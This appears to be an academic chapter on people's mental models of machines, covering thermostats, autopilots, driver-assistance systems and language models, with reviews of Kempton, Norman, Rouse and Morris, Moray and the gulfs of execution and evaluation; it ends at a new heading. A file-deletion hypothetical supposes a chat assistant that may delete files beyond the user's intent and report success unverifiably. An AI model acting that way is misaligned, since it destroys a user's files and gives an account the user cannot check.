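# Operators' Mental Models of Automated Systems and Why They Go Wrong

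## Mental models of machines: the basic ideas

A mental model of a machine is what a person believes about how the machine behaves or works. People use these beliefs to explain what a machine has just done and to predict what it will do next, and they act on them whether or not they are true. Psychologists, anthropologists and engineers have studied mental models closely since the early 1980s, on machines ranging from pocket calculators to airliners. The home thermostat has become the standard simple example. Thermostats have one dial, and most people have used them. Nobody is tested on how they work, so people have largely worked out their beliefs about them themselves or picked them up from others.

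### Two theories of the thermostat

The anthropologist Willett Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed Michigan residents about how their heating worked and how they used it. He found that they held two theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on or off to keep the room near the setting. The furnace runs at a single rate, so the dial can change only how long it runs. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat the furnace gives out, as the knob on a gas stove controls the flame. Heating engineers accept the feedback theory as a simplified version of their own.

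The clearest account of the valve theory came from a well-educated man in his thirties whom Kempton calls Bill. He compared the dial to a car's gas pedal, because he thought that turning it further made the system put out more power. If he felt cold, he might turn the dial up high for a while and then turn it down. But he thought this rather sinful, so he sometimes set the temperature he wanted and put up with the cold until the house reached it. A believer in the feedback theory would do the same, so at those times an observer who saw only the dial could not have known which theory he held.

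Kempton called both explanations folk theories, meaning that people share them and acquire them from everyday experience and conversation. He had no national survey of how common the valve theory was. Of the 12 people in his most detailed interviews, two held it in full and at least three more in part. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of residents thought a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. Among 43 college students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have turned the dial past the temperature they wanted, depending on which questions about similar situations they had answered first. From these small samples Kempton made a rough estimate, now old, that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

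Suppose two people, one with each theory, come home at six on a cold evening. Both houses have cooled to 60 °F (16 °C), both people want 68 °F (20 °C), and both have an ordinary furnace that heats at only one rate.

| Time | Feedback theory | Valve theory | The furnaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pm | Sets 68 | Sets 85, to heat the house fast | Both run at the same rate |
| Air reaches 68 °F | Leaves the dial alone | Waits to feel warm, then turns down to 70 | The first shuts off; the second runs on until the dial goes down |
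| 9 pm, colder outside | Leaves the dial alone | Turns up to 72, to balance the greater loss | Both run more often |
| 11 pm, bedtime | Sets 60, or leaves it at 68 | Sets 60, because less heat means less fuel | Each stays off until the house has cooled to its setting |

Until the air reaches 68 °F, both houses warm at the same speed and use the same amount of fuel, despite their different dial settings. After that, the valve theorist has to turn his dial down, and he wastes fuel if he forgets. But walls, furniture and clothing warm more slowly than air, so a person who has just come in from the cold still feels chilly when the air is at the right temperature. A short spell of warmer air does help, so the valve theory recommends the right action here, though for a wrong reason.

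The more accurate theory of the thermostat can cost money at bedtime. One woman told Kempton that her husband saw no point in lowering the setting from 65 to 55 °F, because the furnace would then have to reheat every object in the house. The husband understood the thermostat correctly but not how a house loses heat. A house loses heat in proportion to the difference between the temperatures inside and outside, so with 30 °F outdoors a house at 60 °F loses heat about a fifth more slowly than one at 68 °F. Reheating the house in the morning only replaces heat it lost while the furnace was off, so the total heat needed for the night still falls. Someone who holds the valve theory doesn't need this reasoning, because he already believes that a lower setting burns less fuel.

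Kempton therefore warned that if everyone adopted the feedback theory, some people would lose their reason for turning the heating down at night, and he thought this loss would far outweigh the savings from managing the dial better. Later writers have put the point more strongly. Doyle (1997), in *The Cognitive Psychology of Systems Thinking*, cites Kempton as having found that people with a more accurate model can be less likely to do the desired thing. Kempton supported this with interviews and an argument, but he had not compared the fuel bills of people who held the two theories, and he wrote that the question was still open.

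Kempton's companion paper, *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss* (1986), comes closest to a measurement. It matched interviews with instrument records in a few Michigan houses. One couple described the feedback theory well and moved their dial in a regular daily pattern. In another house the setting wandered between 50 and 86 °F as people felt cold or hot. Jonelle, the head of that household, could describe how the furnace cycled on and off, but she also believed that a higher setting brought a "high heat", so she held parts of both theories. The following year a new head of household left the dial at one slightly higher setting all day, and the house used more energy. This comparison shows only that constant fiddling need not be wasteful, because it covers a single house, with a rough correction for the weather, a different person in charge and a warmer setting.

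Later British studies have not settled the question. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* matched some householders to Kempton's feedback theory, but also described inaccurate models of the heating system as a whole. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* tracked radiator settings in 47 flats for a year and found that about a quarter of the households hardly touched the controls, which may reflect the feedback theory or a lack of interest.

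### Designer, user and system image

The target system is the actual machine that a mental model is about. In the husband's case, the target system was larger than he supposed because it included the walls and the weather as well as the thermostat. The system image lies between the target system and the user, and is everything about the machine that the user can see or read.

In *Cognitive Engineering*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1986) built on these ideas to draw a distinction that designers still use, between the designer's conception of a system (the Design Model) and the user's (the User's Model). Users have no access to the Design Model, so they have to construct their own from what Norman calls the System Image, which includes the knobs, dials, displays, manual, help pages and error messages. Norman adds that people do not always read the documentation, so they have to rely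 mostly on the device itself. In his later essay *Design as Communication*, he writes that the designer communicates with the user only through the product.

Norman used his own refrigerator as an example of controls that give people the wrong mental model. It had two controls, labeled "freezer" and "fresh food", and a plate that listed a pair of settings for each thing an owner might want. The labels suggest two independent thermostats, but Norman found that the controls affected each other. He suspected that the refrigerator had only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism, and that one control set the thermostat while the other divided the cold air between the compartments. The plate asked owners to allow 24 hours for the temperature to settle, so by the time they could judge an adjustment they had probably forgotten what it was. He thought a plain description of the mechanism would have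 made the controls workable. His example of the opposite case was VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program. Its commands were cryptic, but its grid of figures matched the way accountants already thought about budgets, and they took to it.

A system is opaque when a user cannot see or work out from the interface why it acts as it does. Norman's later essay gives the small example of a grey menu item, which shows that a command is unavailable but not why, or what the user could do about it. He described a larger version of the problem in 1986, when he wrote that "intelligent" tools may leave the user as a bystander watching unexplained operations.

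People can do a lot with a system without knowing how it works. A functional model consists of beliefs about what a system does when a person uses it in a given way, and a structural model consists of beliefs about the parts inside and how they produce that behaviour. Hudson's *Mental Models, Metaphor and Design* illustrates functional knowledge with people who shut down a computer before they switch off the power but have no idea why they should. Someone who knows that the computer may still be writing files to its disk has part of a structural model, and can judge what a power cut might have damaged. UC Irvine's course notes, *Mental models*, recommend functional models for everyday use and structural models for breakdowns, and add that structural models are hard to acquire from use alone. Bill's valve theory was a false structural model, but it gave him a fairly good functional one.

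Psychologists disagree about what a mental model is, and not everyone uses the term so broadly. The US National Research Council's report *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* reserves it for knowledge of how a system works that a person can "run" in the head to try out an action before taking it. The report classes memorised steps separately. Many users of one university's computer system, for instance, printed their files by typing long strings that were close to nonsense to them, and had no way to work out what to do when a string failed.

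A mode is a setting under which a machine follows one set of rules, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. On many thermostats, raising the set temperature can start the furnace in heating mode or stop the air conditioner in cooling mode. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect, often without any fault. For example, a driver sets adaptive cruise control to 70 miles an hour, then follows a slow truck for ten minutes while the car keeps its distance. When the truck turns off, the car accelerates hard towards 70, as its engineers intended, which can startle a driver who has forgotten the setting.

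### Where beliefs come from, and two ways they fail

*Some Observations on Mental Models* traces people's beliefs about machines to observation, instruction and inference. Instruction is often the weakest source. Bill had been told once or twice how the thermostat worked, but he had forgotten. When Kempton interviewed him, he more or less invented the feedback theory while trying to explain why his parents' furnace came on by itself at night. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten that theory too, and had probably gone back to his old way of using the dial.

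People infer much of how a machine works by analogy with familiar machines. Bill's list of things that worked like a thermostat included the gas pedal, the electric mixer and the tap. Kempton points out that a home contains many more valves than self-regulating devices, so a person who reasons from other household objects will usually conclude that a thermostat works like a valve. People also form beliefs from names and displays, such as the labels on Norman's refrigerator.

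Experience should correct these errors, but it sometimes reinforces them. Bill remembered that the vents in his childhood home felt hotter at higher settings. Jonelle had noticed that nothing seemed to happen when she turned the dial up to 70, and that she had to go past that to hear the furnace start. She took this as evidence that the furnace needed a bigger push, though a thermostat that allows a few degrees of slack around its setting could produce the same effect. People also mix up their experience of similar machines. The calculator users whom Norman watched pressed the CLEAR key several times before each problem, whichever calculator they had, although only the simplest type needed clearing at all. They admitted that the extra presses were probably pointless, but Norman thought the habit reasonable, since one rule that is safe on every machine is easier to remember than a separate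 rule for each.

The resulting models can be incomplete, like that of the husband who understood the thermostat but knew nothing about heat loss, or false, like Bill's belief about the furnace. Both faults can lead to false conclusions, but they need different corrections. The husband needs to learn about heat loss, while Bill has to replace a theory that has served him well, which people resist. Three people who held the feedback theory told Kempton that they had repeatedly tried, without success, to talk a husband or wife out of turning up the dial to heat the house faster.

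### Three machines

An airliner's autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold targets, such as a heading, altitude or rate of descent, which the pilots can select on a panel. The flight management system (FMS) is the computer that stores the planned route, altitudes and speeds. It can also supply the targets, so that the aircraft turns and descends along the plan without the pilots touching the panel. Each of these ways of flying is a mode, and short labels on the pilots' displays show which modes are active. Pilots have to know what every mode does and when the system changes modes on its own, as it does when the aircraft nears a selected altitude and levels off. Airline pilots receive formal training in all this, but tests still find gaps in their knowledge.

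Many cars can now steer and keep their distance on main roads. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has set and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. Lane centring uses a camera to detect the lane markings and steers between them. In the common form of these systems, the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Fixed rules largely govern the speed and the gap, but the software that recognises lanes and vehicles is usually trained on examples, and it can miss a faded line or a stopped truck. Most drivers have no training with the system and rely on the manual, the dashboard symbols, the product name and their recent experience with the car.

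A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and composes a reply, piece by piece, to whatever the user types, which is called the prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT show the user little more than an empty box, with no list of what the program can do or where it tends to fail, so nearly all of the system image consists of the replies. Because the replies read as though a person wrote them, a person is the most convenient analogy. The program usually chooses each piece partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a poor one the next. The company may also replace the model while the screen stays the same.

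A thermostat or an autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote, so it gives the same result whenever the input and conditions are the same. A user who predicts it wrongly can in principle find out which rule or condition they missed. A language model, like a car's lane-recognition system, is a statistical system. Its behaviour comes from data and is right only some of the time, so even a user who understands it well can often say only which cases it is likely to get wrong.

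## Theory: what a mental model is, and the doubts about it

In its broad sense, the term "mental model" covers both Bill's theory of the furnace and the accountant's understanding of a spreadsheet. Psychologists and engineers have mostly wanted a narrower definition, but they have disagreed about what it should be.

### Where the idea came from

The British psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people build internal models of external events. According to Doyle and Ford's *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research* (1998), he defined a model as any physical system whose parts are related in similar ways to those of the process it imitates, so that it works in the same way. One of his examples was a tide-predicting machine, whose pulleys add up the separate rises and falls that make up a tide. Its operator can read off the height of the water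 in a harbour on a future date, although the machine looks nothing like the sea. Craik thought that the brain does something similar when a person foresees the result of an action.

Forty years later the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird developed this into a theory of reasoning in *Mental Models* (1983). He proposed that people who hear some facts build a sort of mental diagram of a situation that fits them, then read conclusions off the diagram. Suppose someone learns that the fork is to the left of the plate and the plate is to the left of the cup. Only one arrangement fits, and it shows that the fork is to the left of the cup, which was in neither statement. If they learn only that the fork and the plate are both to the left of the cup, two arrangements fit, and a person who builds just one may wrongly conclude that the fork is to the left of the plate. Johnson-Laird explained many errors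 of logic as failures to build every diagram that the facts allow. Other psychologists objected that people reason with abstract rules instead, or with both, and Doyle and Ford still described the dispute as open in 1998.

Also in 1983, Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited a collection with the same title, *Mental Models*. Its chapters deal with what people know about particular things, such as electric circuits, moving objects, calculators and Micronesian navigation. Gentner's chapter examines people who think of electric current as flowing water or a moving crowd and apply conclusions about the water or crowd to the circuit. The book includes Norman's calculator study.

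Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, point out that engineers researching manual control, who study people steering vehicles and tracking targets, had already been using the concept for at least twenty years. To calculate how well a helmsman could steer a ship, they had to assume something about how he expected the ship to respond, and they called that assumption his internal model. Human factors, the study of people at work with machines, therefore inherited the term from two sources, one using it for an assumption in a calculation and the other for a description of what somebody understands.

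### One name for two things

The diagram of the fork and the plate lasts a few seconds, while Bill held his theory of the thermostat, on and off, for years. Both are called mental models, but evidence about one is not evidence about the other. For example, an experiment on syllogisms cannot show that pilots have a lasting picture of the autopilot.

A person often uses both lasting knowledge of a system and a temporary picture of its current state. When an aircraft climbs unexpectedly, the pilot uses knowledge of the modes to work out what the aircraft is doing now. The resulting picture can be wrong even if the knowledge is right, for example because the pilot misread a label on the display.

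Doyle and Ford write for system dynamics, a field that simulates feedback in companies, cities and economies. They reserve "mental model" for a fairly lasting structure in long-term memory that a person can describe and that preserves the system's structure as the person perceives it. They borrow the term "dynamic problem representation" for what people build while they decide. In their account, a mental model must be small enough to hold in mind at once, which they take to mean about seven chunks of information. It also needs at least two variables and two causal links, enough to close a loop.

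Under the lower limit, the feedback theory of the thermostat just qualifies as a mental model, since the room and the furnace affect each other. "A higher setting makes more heat" does not qualify because it is a single causal claim, which Doyle and Ford would call an assumption or a belief. That seems too strict for the study of machines, where single false beliefs cause much of the harm. Their distinction between lasting and temporary models is more useful, and human factors researchers usually mean the lasting kind. Kieras and Bovair, in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, call it a "device model", meaning the user's knowledge of the mechanisms inside the device.

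### Describing, explaining, predicting

Rouse and Morris looked at what researchers in different fields wanted mental models for, and built a definition from the overlap. Mental models, on their definition, are the mechanisms by which people can do the following:

- describe a system's purpose and form (why it exists and what it looks like);
- explain how it functions and the state it is in now;
- predict the states it will be in later.

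They chose this form because they worried that "mental model" was turning into another word for knowledge. If that happened, they wrote, the field might discover only that people have to know something to do their jobs. Their definition does not remove the problem, as they admitted, but it does name particular kinds of knowledge and their uses. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* narrows the definition further by dropping descriptions of purpose and form, on the grounds that these give little help to someone trying to use the system.

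After defining mental models, Rouse and Morris asked whether anyone could identify one. Norman had already described the difficulty, using t for the machine and M(t) for the user's mental model of it. A researcher can only form a conception of M(t), written C(M(t)), which is a model of a model. Rouse and Morris reviewed the methods for arriving at C(M(t)) and found a weakness in each.

One way to study mental models is to compare groups in an experiment. Kessel and Wickens trained some people to detect failures while controlling a system by hand, and others while watching an automatic controller. When both groups later monitored the automatic system, the manual group detected failures better. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two groups had developed different mental models. But the manual group may simply have learned which signs to look for, and Rouse and Morris thought that researchers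 paid too little attention to this possibility. The same doubt applies to studies in which people predict the next value in a series of numbers. Researchers in three such studies concluded that people's models give the wrong weight to past values. But the participants might have been watching for visual patterns, such as how often the line reversed, and might have had the best possible model for those cues.

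Another way to infer a person's mental model is to assume one, calculate how someone who held it would perform, and adjust the assumption until the calculation matches the data. This works if the person's model is perfect, because there is only one perfect model and an engineer can derive it from the machine. But there are infinitely many imperfect models. For example, a helmsman who keeps turning the wheel back too late may believe that the ship stops turning sooner than it does. He may know the ship well but misjudge how fast it is turning at the moment. Or he may have everything right and not mind a little overshoot. A modeller can fit his steering with any of these explanations, so a good fit does not show which is true.

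Asking people directly about their mental models avoids the problem of infinitely many possible models, but it has other problems. Air traffic controllers found it hard to put their "picture" of the traffic into words. Operators of a simulated process plant explained what they would do, or perhaps what they thought they should do, and then did something else. Rouse and Morris concluded that thinking aloud shows what people are thinking about but gives little direct information about how they think.

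They thought mental models were easier to identify in some tasks than in others. Inference from behaviour works best when the task leaves people little choice, because they must adapt to the machine or fail. Verbal reports work best when people use the model consciously, as when they diagnose a fault step by step. Models are hardest to identify when people have free choice and use the model unconsciously, as when they judge other people.

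Rouse and Morris ended by comparing the study of mental models to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the momentum of a particle. They suggested that close questioning about a person's current mental model will change how it develops, since people learn from being questioned, while gentler methods leave more doubt about the current model. Most interviewers would recognise this problem. Bill, for example, invented the feedback theory in the middle of an interview. The comparison with physics adds little, though, and Rouse and Morris themselves called it pure conjecture. They advised researchers to stop looking for the true model and ask whether the model they attribute to someone helps them design machines and train people.

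### Models as simplifications of the machine

In *A lattice theory approach to the structure of mental models* (1990), the psychologist Neville Moray tried to explain more exactly how a person's model can differ from the machine and still be useful. He treated an operator's beliefs as a lattice, a kind of ordered network in which each link means "is caused by". An operator can have several lattices for one plant, covering its purposes, its mechanics or its physical layout. Homomorphisms connect these lattices to each other and to the real plant. A homomorphism is a mapping that may merge many items into one but preserves the relations between them.

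For example, two pumps, A and B, feed a tank through a pipe that can carry only as much as one pump delivers. The operator merges them into "the supply", which is either on or off.

| Pumps running | Operator's state | Does water reach the tank? | Does it still, after someone stops pump A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Supply on | Yes | Yes |
| A only | Supply on | Yes | No |
| B only | Supply on | Yes | Yes |
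| Neither | Supply off | No | No |

The operator's mental model combines three states of the machine into one. This does no harm while nobody touches the pumps, because the tank fills in all three states, but it causes trouble when someone wants to stop pump A for repair.

The condition for a safe simplification is easy to write down. Let m(s) be the operator's state when the machine is in state s. Let F(s, a) be the state the machine moves to after action a, and G(m(s), a) the state the operator expects. The simplification is faithful if

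m(F(s, a)) = G(m(s), a)

for every state s and every action a. For the action "stop pump A" it fails, because two machine states that the operator cannot tell apart lead to different results, and no single expectation can be right for both. So whether a simplified model is good enough depends on which actions its owner will take.

Moray lists three sources of error, which the same tank can illustrate. First, the operator may have linked causes wrongly, for instance by believing that the low-pressure alarm stops the pumps when a blocked filter causes both the alarm and the stoppage. Second, engineers may alter the plant, say by putting the pumps on separate power supplies, while the operator's model stays as it was. Third, the operator may need to work backwards from the simplified model to the machine, where one item in the model corresponds to several in the machine. Knowing that "the supply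 has failed", for example, does not tell him which pump to inspect. Only the first is a false belief in the ordinary sense, and in the third, everything the operator believes may be true.

### Goals and devices

Moray's example suits plants, where operators worry about causes. Computer users have a different problem, because much of what a computer holds represents something else. Payne, Squibb and Howes (1990) proposed that a user keeps track of two sets of possible states. The goal space contains the states of the task that the user cares about, such as a letter with its paragraphs in the right order. The device space contains the states the machine can be in. The user has to know how the device space represents the goal space. This link gives the yoked state space hypothesis its name.

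Suppose a person who has only ever written on paper wants to join two paragraphs in a word processor. On paper, the gap between paragraphs is only blank space, but in a word processor it is usually a character that somebody typed, and deleting that character joins the paragraphs. The person doesn't know that the word processor treats the gap as an object, and can learn this without knowing about memory chips or files.

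Studies of people learning early word processors fit the idea quite well. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* describes learners who treated the program as a typewriter. They had little difficulty with the letter keys but more with the backspace and return keys, which work differently on the two machines. The yoked account predicts this pattern, because typing a letter produces a letter on both machines, while pressing return creates an object in the text only on the word processor. Some things, such as the clipboard, exist only in the device space, so a user who copies one passage and then another may be puzzled to find the first one gone.

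Payne, Howes and Hill (1992), in *Conceptual instructions derived from an analysis of device models*, concluded from this that instructions should explain how objects in the device map onto objects in the user's task. This rule is more specific than the usual advice to explain how the system works, so it is easier to disprove.

### The doubts

Researchers have complained about the lack of an agreed definition for almost as long as the term has been popular. John Wilson and Andrew Rutherford made the point in a 1989 review for human factors researchers. Doyle and Ford found disagreement over whether mental models are deeply ingrained or fleeting, whether they are images, concepts or beliefs, and whether people can report them. Definitions have also continued to broaden. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* describes a field study of eight petrochemical panel operators,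 after which the researchers expanded their definition from an understanding of how something works to include how it fails and what workarounds exist.

Researchers can partly resolve this confusion by stating which kind of belief a study is about. Doyle and Ford agree, arguing that having a shared list of names matters more than which structure gets which name. They also found that nearly all the cognitive definitions agree on one point, that the structure of the model mirrors the structure of the system as the person perceives it. But defining terms afterward does not make existing results easier to combine, because research groups choose their methods of questioning to suit their own definitions.

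A more damaging objection is that the concept can explain anything. Whatever an operator does, an ingenious researcher can think of a belief that would make it sensible, as with the helmsman. If the action is the only evidence for the belief, "he had the wrong mental model" merely restates that he did the wrong thing. But a researcher can attribute a model on one set of evidence and test it on another. Kempton based the valve theory on what people said in interviews, and it predicts how they use their thermostats, for example that they turn the dial up as the night gets colder. The theory could have fitted what people said but failed to predict how they set the dial. Explanations made up after the event lack this independent test.

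A serious rival explanation is that people have memorised what to do and have no model at all. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* describes methods that treat skilled use as a set of goals, each with its stored sequence of actions. These methods predict fairly accurately how long an expert takes over a routine task. They explain little about unfamiliar situations or about errors, which even skilled users spend at least a quarter of their time making and correcting. Mental models, by contrast, account for mistakes and improvisation but not for the details of routine behaviour. The 1987 report therefore listed, as one of its research needs, evidence that people have and use mental models. Nine years later, the abstract of a symposium, *New Methods for Modeling Human-Machine Interaction*, still reported little evidence of what structure people's models have or how they affect performance.

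Even when people have beliefs about a machine, those beliefs may not form a coherent model. In a study by Mayer and Bayman, some experienced calculator users thought the machine calculated as soon as they pressed a number key, others when they pressed an operation key such as plus, and others only when they pressed equals. In another study, a student decided that the plus and equals keys did nothing, because pressing them made no visible change to the display. Norman found that people's knowledge of devices was full of gaps and inconsistencies, and that they were unsure even of things they had right. Kempton's Cambridge students fit this pattern, since the share who would overshoot with the dial depended on which questions they had just answered. If each student had held one complete theory, the order of the questions should have made little difference.

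This objection seems largely correct about many users, and the best reply accepts it. A fragment can still guide action and still be false, but a researcher can no longer claim that "she believes the valve theory", only that "she reasons as if the thermostat were a valve when the room is cold". This narrower claim needs more evidence, because the researcher has to show when people use each fragment. The answer to a single interview question is also a poor guide to what somebody will do at another time.

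Some habits also persist after the mistaken belief has been corrected. In Norman's calculator study, people thought aloud while working through arithmetic problems, and he questioned them afterwards. Besides the extra presses of CLEAR, some pressed ENTER twice on a type of calculator that needed only one press, and said that this was a superstition. One woman wrote down partial results instead of relying on the calculator's memory, which she was afraid of wiping. When people do things they know to be pointless, their beliefs about the machine do not seem to determine their behaviour.

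Norman's answer was that users' models included beliefs about themselves. They knew that they forgot things and that keys sometimes failed to register, and an extra press took almost no effort. Such an explanation could easily be invented to fit the behaviour, but his observations provide a partial check. One person who had to clear the display in the middle of a problem hesitated, unsure whether this would also erase the stored figures, and the others had similar doubts about what each key cleared. Caution would explain why people pressed too often when an extra press was harmless and too seldom when it might erase their work, whereas mindless habit would explain only the extra presses.

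That reply does not cover every case. Rouse and Morris review several studies of physics students whose intuitive idea that a moving object must have a force pushing it survived college courses that taught otherwise. Without weighing any trade-off, the students had kept the old idea alongside the new one, perhaps because it rarely fails in everyday life. Similarly, a user who passes a test on the correct model of a machine may still act on an earlier one, particularly when something unfamiliar happens.

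### What a testable version must predict

Norman required that both a mental model and the researcher's conception of it have predictive power. The researcher's conception must also include the limits on the person's memory and reasoning. This standard is hard to meet because, to predict what an operator will do, a researcher needs to know what the operator believes, which signs of the machine's state he notices, and how many steps ahead he can think. An error about any of these could make the prediction fail, so a good experiment varies one and holds the other two constant.

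The most informative predictions are about cases the person has never practised. Someone who has memorised a printing command will do as well as someone who understands what each part of it does, until the command fails. The person who memorised it then has no basis for choosing a repair, but the researcher should be able to predict which repairs the person who understands it will try.

A testable model must also predict particular errors. The operator whose model merges the pumps should stop pump A without concern when it is the only one running, and be surprised when the water stops. Simple carelessness would produce mistakes at other times too. A test can distinguish two candidate models only where their predictions differ, so the evenings when Bill put up with the cold can't be used.

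Finally, the concept has to allow for people who perform well without a mental model. In some simulations, people learn to control systems they cannot describe, so a researcher cannot infer a mental model from successful control alone, or a lack of skill from a poor description. Because a language model is a statistical system, the researcher has to ask how often the user expects it to get each kind of question wrong, and compare those expectations with its error rates over many questions.

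## Theory: the gulfs of execution and evaluation

A person's beliefs about a machine matter at particular moments in a task, such as when he picks a control or reads a display. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) devised a way of sorting these moments. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, they tried to explain why some programs make people feel they are handling a drawing or a table of figures directly, while others make them feel they are sending messages about it. They argued that two gulfs separate a person's goals from a machine. The gulf of execution is the distance between what the person wants and the actions the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the system shows and what the person needs to know about its state.

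In Norman's example of a bath with separate hot and cold taps, the bather has to cross both gulfs. He cares about water temperature and total flow, but the taps control the flows of hot and cold water. To make the water hotter without changing the total flow, he has to open the hot tap and close the cold one by the same amount. If each tap has its own spout, he also has trouble telling whether the mixture is right. A shared spout narrows the gulf of evaluation. A single lever that moves one way for temperature and another for flow narrows the gulf of execution, but it hides the two pipes, so Norman thought first-time users would find it a little harder to understand.

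### The seven stages of action

Norman divided the crossing of the two gulfs into seven stages. A person establishes a goal, forms an intention, specifies a sequence of actions and executes it. They then perceive the state of the system, interpret it and evaluate it against the goal. A goal is a state the person wants to bring about, and an intention is a decision to act to reach it.

In Norman's example, a man prints a draft of a letter and dislikes how it looks. He first intends only to improve it, which leaves most of the method undecided. He then decides to replace the indented paragraphs with block paragraphs. On his system this means changing every ".pp" code in the file to ".sp", and he has to work out which editing commands will do that. To check the result, he has to form another intention, to format and print the file again. If the new printout still looks wrong, he may have chosen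 the wrong layout, code or command, and he needs a correct model of the system to tell which.

Norman offered the stages as an approximation. He had used four in earlier talks, and he did not believe that clean, separate stages exist in the mind. People skip some and repeat others.

### Two kinds of distance

Hutchins and colleagues distinguished two kinds of distance within each gulf. Semantic distance is the gap between what users want to say and the meanings the interface provides. They judged it by asking whether users can say what they want at all, and whether they can say it concisely. Articulatory distance is the gap between the meaning of an action or display and its physical form. It is shorter when users move a cursor with a mouse than when they type a command, because the hand's movement resembles the cursor's.

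The same distinction applies to displays. Suppose an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises, but the gauge shows only the current level. He has to work out the rate by watching the gauge and comparing readings in his head. Displaying the rate itself shortens the semantic distance. Showing the same rates in a moving graph instead of a column of numbers would also shorten the articulatory distance.

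Both distances depend on the task as well as the interface. Hutchins and colleagues compared a piano with a violin. The piano is more direct for playing middle C, because the player only has to press one key, while a violinist has to put a finger in exactly the right place and draw the bow. But the violin is more direct for adding vibrato, because the violinist touches the string and the pianist does not.

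Practice can hide a wide gulf of execution. One expert user of the text editor vi said that he only had to think "delete that word" for his fingers to type "dw". Hutchins and colleagues replied that he had learned to cross the gulf quickly but that it was as wide as ever. Beginners still face it, and so presumably does the expert when he needs a command he has not practiced.

They also contrasted two metaphors for an interface. In a conversation, the user describes what he wants to an intermediary, which acts on a world he cannot see. In a model world, the user acts on objects on the screen and sees them change.

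### Deleting files in three ways

Suppose a student's laptop is nearly full, and she decides to delete the old drafts of her thesis. The folder holds twelve drafts, draft1.docx to draft12.docx, along with the finished thesis and draft-lease.pdf, the contract for her flat. She could type a command, drag icons to a bin, or ask a chat assistant that has access to her files. The usability researcher Nielsen calls the Unix command line and the Macintosh file window the canonical examples of the first two kinds of interface. Her goal is the same with all three, and it rests on the belief that deleting the drafts will free enough space. At the six later stages, she needs different beliefs for each interface.

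| Stage | Command line | Window of icons | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | One pattern can stand for many files | Each icon stands for the file itself, not a shortcut to it | The assistant can reach this folder and delete files in it |
| Specifying the actions | `rm` deletes, and `draft*` means every name that begins with "draft" | Dragging icons to the bin deletes the files | "Delete my old thesis drafts" will pick out the files she has in mind |
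| Executing them | Every character counts: `rm draft *`, with a stray space, would delete every visible file in the folder | Holding down a key while clicking adds a file to the selection | Spelling and phrasing hardly matter |
| Perceiving the result | A fresh prompt is all there is to see | The icons have left the window | The reply, "I've deleted your old drafts", is the thing to read |
| Interpreting it | No message means that the command worked | The files are in the bin and still take up space | The reply is a true account of what happened |
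| Evaluating it | Only thesis drafts had names beginning with "draft" | Emptying the bin will free the space | The assistant deleted all the drafts and nothing else |

At the command line her last belief is false, and `rm` has deleted the lease without putting it in a bin. She could have found this out beforehand by listing the files that match the pattern. Because the pattern follows a fixed rule, she could rely on what she learned from one such loss.

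In the window she would probably have noticed the lease and left it out, but she would have had to select the drafts by hand, which is tolerable for twelve files but not for 1,200. Hutchins and colleagues conceded that direct manipulation has trouble distinguishing one item from a whole class of items, and that a script usually suits repetitive work better.

The chat assistant lets her describe a whole set of files without learning any code, but she can't find out what happened to the lease from her request or the reply. An assistant that listed the files and waited for her approval would narrow the gulf of evaluation, because she could check the list against what she meant.

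### Why plain language does not remove the gulf

The gulf of execution remains when the student uses plain English, though it seems to disappear because she already knows how to say what she wants. The word "delete" looks no more like deletion than `rm` does. Hutchins and colleagues regarded most words, in human and programming languages alike, as arbitrary signs that people have to learn. The student learned "delete" long ago, so she crosses that articulatory distance by practice. The semantic distance also looks short because she can express her wish concisely, but her words must also produce the right effect.

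A menu lists things the program can do, and a command line rejects a misspelt command. A chat assistant accepts almost any request, so a user can't tell from its acceptance whether a request will succeed. A wrong answer may also look right.

In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) studied 24 spreadsheet users who typed questions in English about tables of data. Codex, a language model adapted for writing code, turned each question into a short program, and the users saw only the program's output. One participant asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won. The program instead counted the games the city had hosted, and nothing about the resulting number revealed the mistake. Of the 293 requests, 55 failed outright with a general error message. When other requests went wrong, the user got output and had to judge whether it was correct.

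The researchers call the user's difficulty "abstraction matching". A user who knows what he wants still has to phrase it at a level of detail that fits what the system can do. Older systems often failed to interpret a badly phrased request. A language model finds some interpretation of almost any request, so the user learns less from each failure.

To fix this, they translated the program back into English steps, written in a fixed style, that the user could edit and send again. For the Super Bowl question, the steps were to select the rows where the host city is New Orleans, select the winner column, and count. A participant who saw these steps said she immediately noticed that the program was using the wrong column.

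Half the participants saw these steps, and the other half used a version built on established advice for phrasing requests. Everyone finished all three tasks, and the groups did not differ significantly in time or in the number of requests. After imperfect answers, however, those who saw the steps went on to the next part of a task 19 times, against 7 in the other group, which Liu and colleagues attribute to their recognising when an answer was partly right. That evidence is modest, because the two researchers who classified the rewritten requests initially agreed on only 57% of them and settled the rest by discussion. Participants also said that the steps increased their trust, but the study did not show that they trusted the right answers.

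Users also adapted their language to the system. One typed "rows where basement not zero" and remarked that it was not quite something a person would say aloud. Hutchins and colleagues described this in 1985 as another way to cross a gulf, in which the user comes to think in the system's terms. Liu and colleagues expected the matching problem to persist as models improved, because people would give better models harder tasks.

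### The gulf of envisioning

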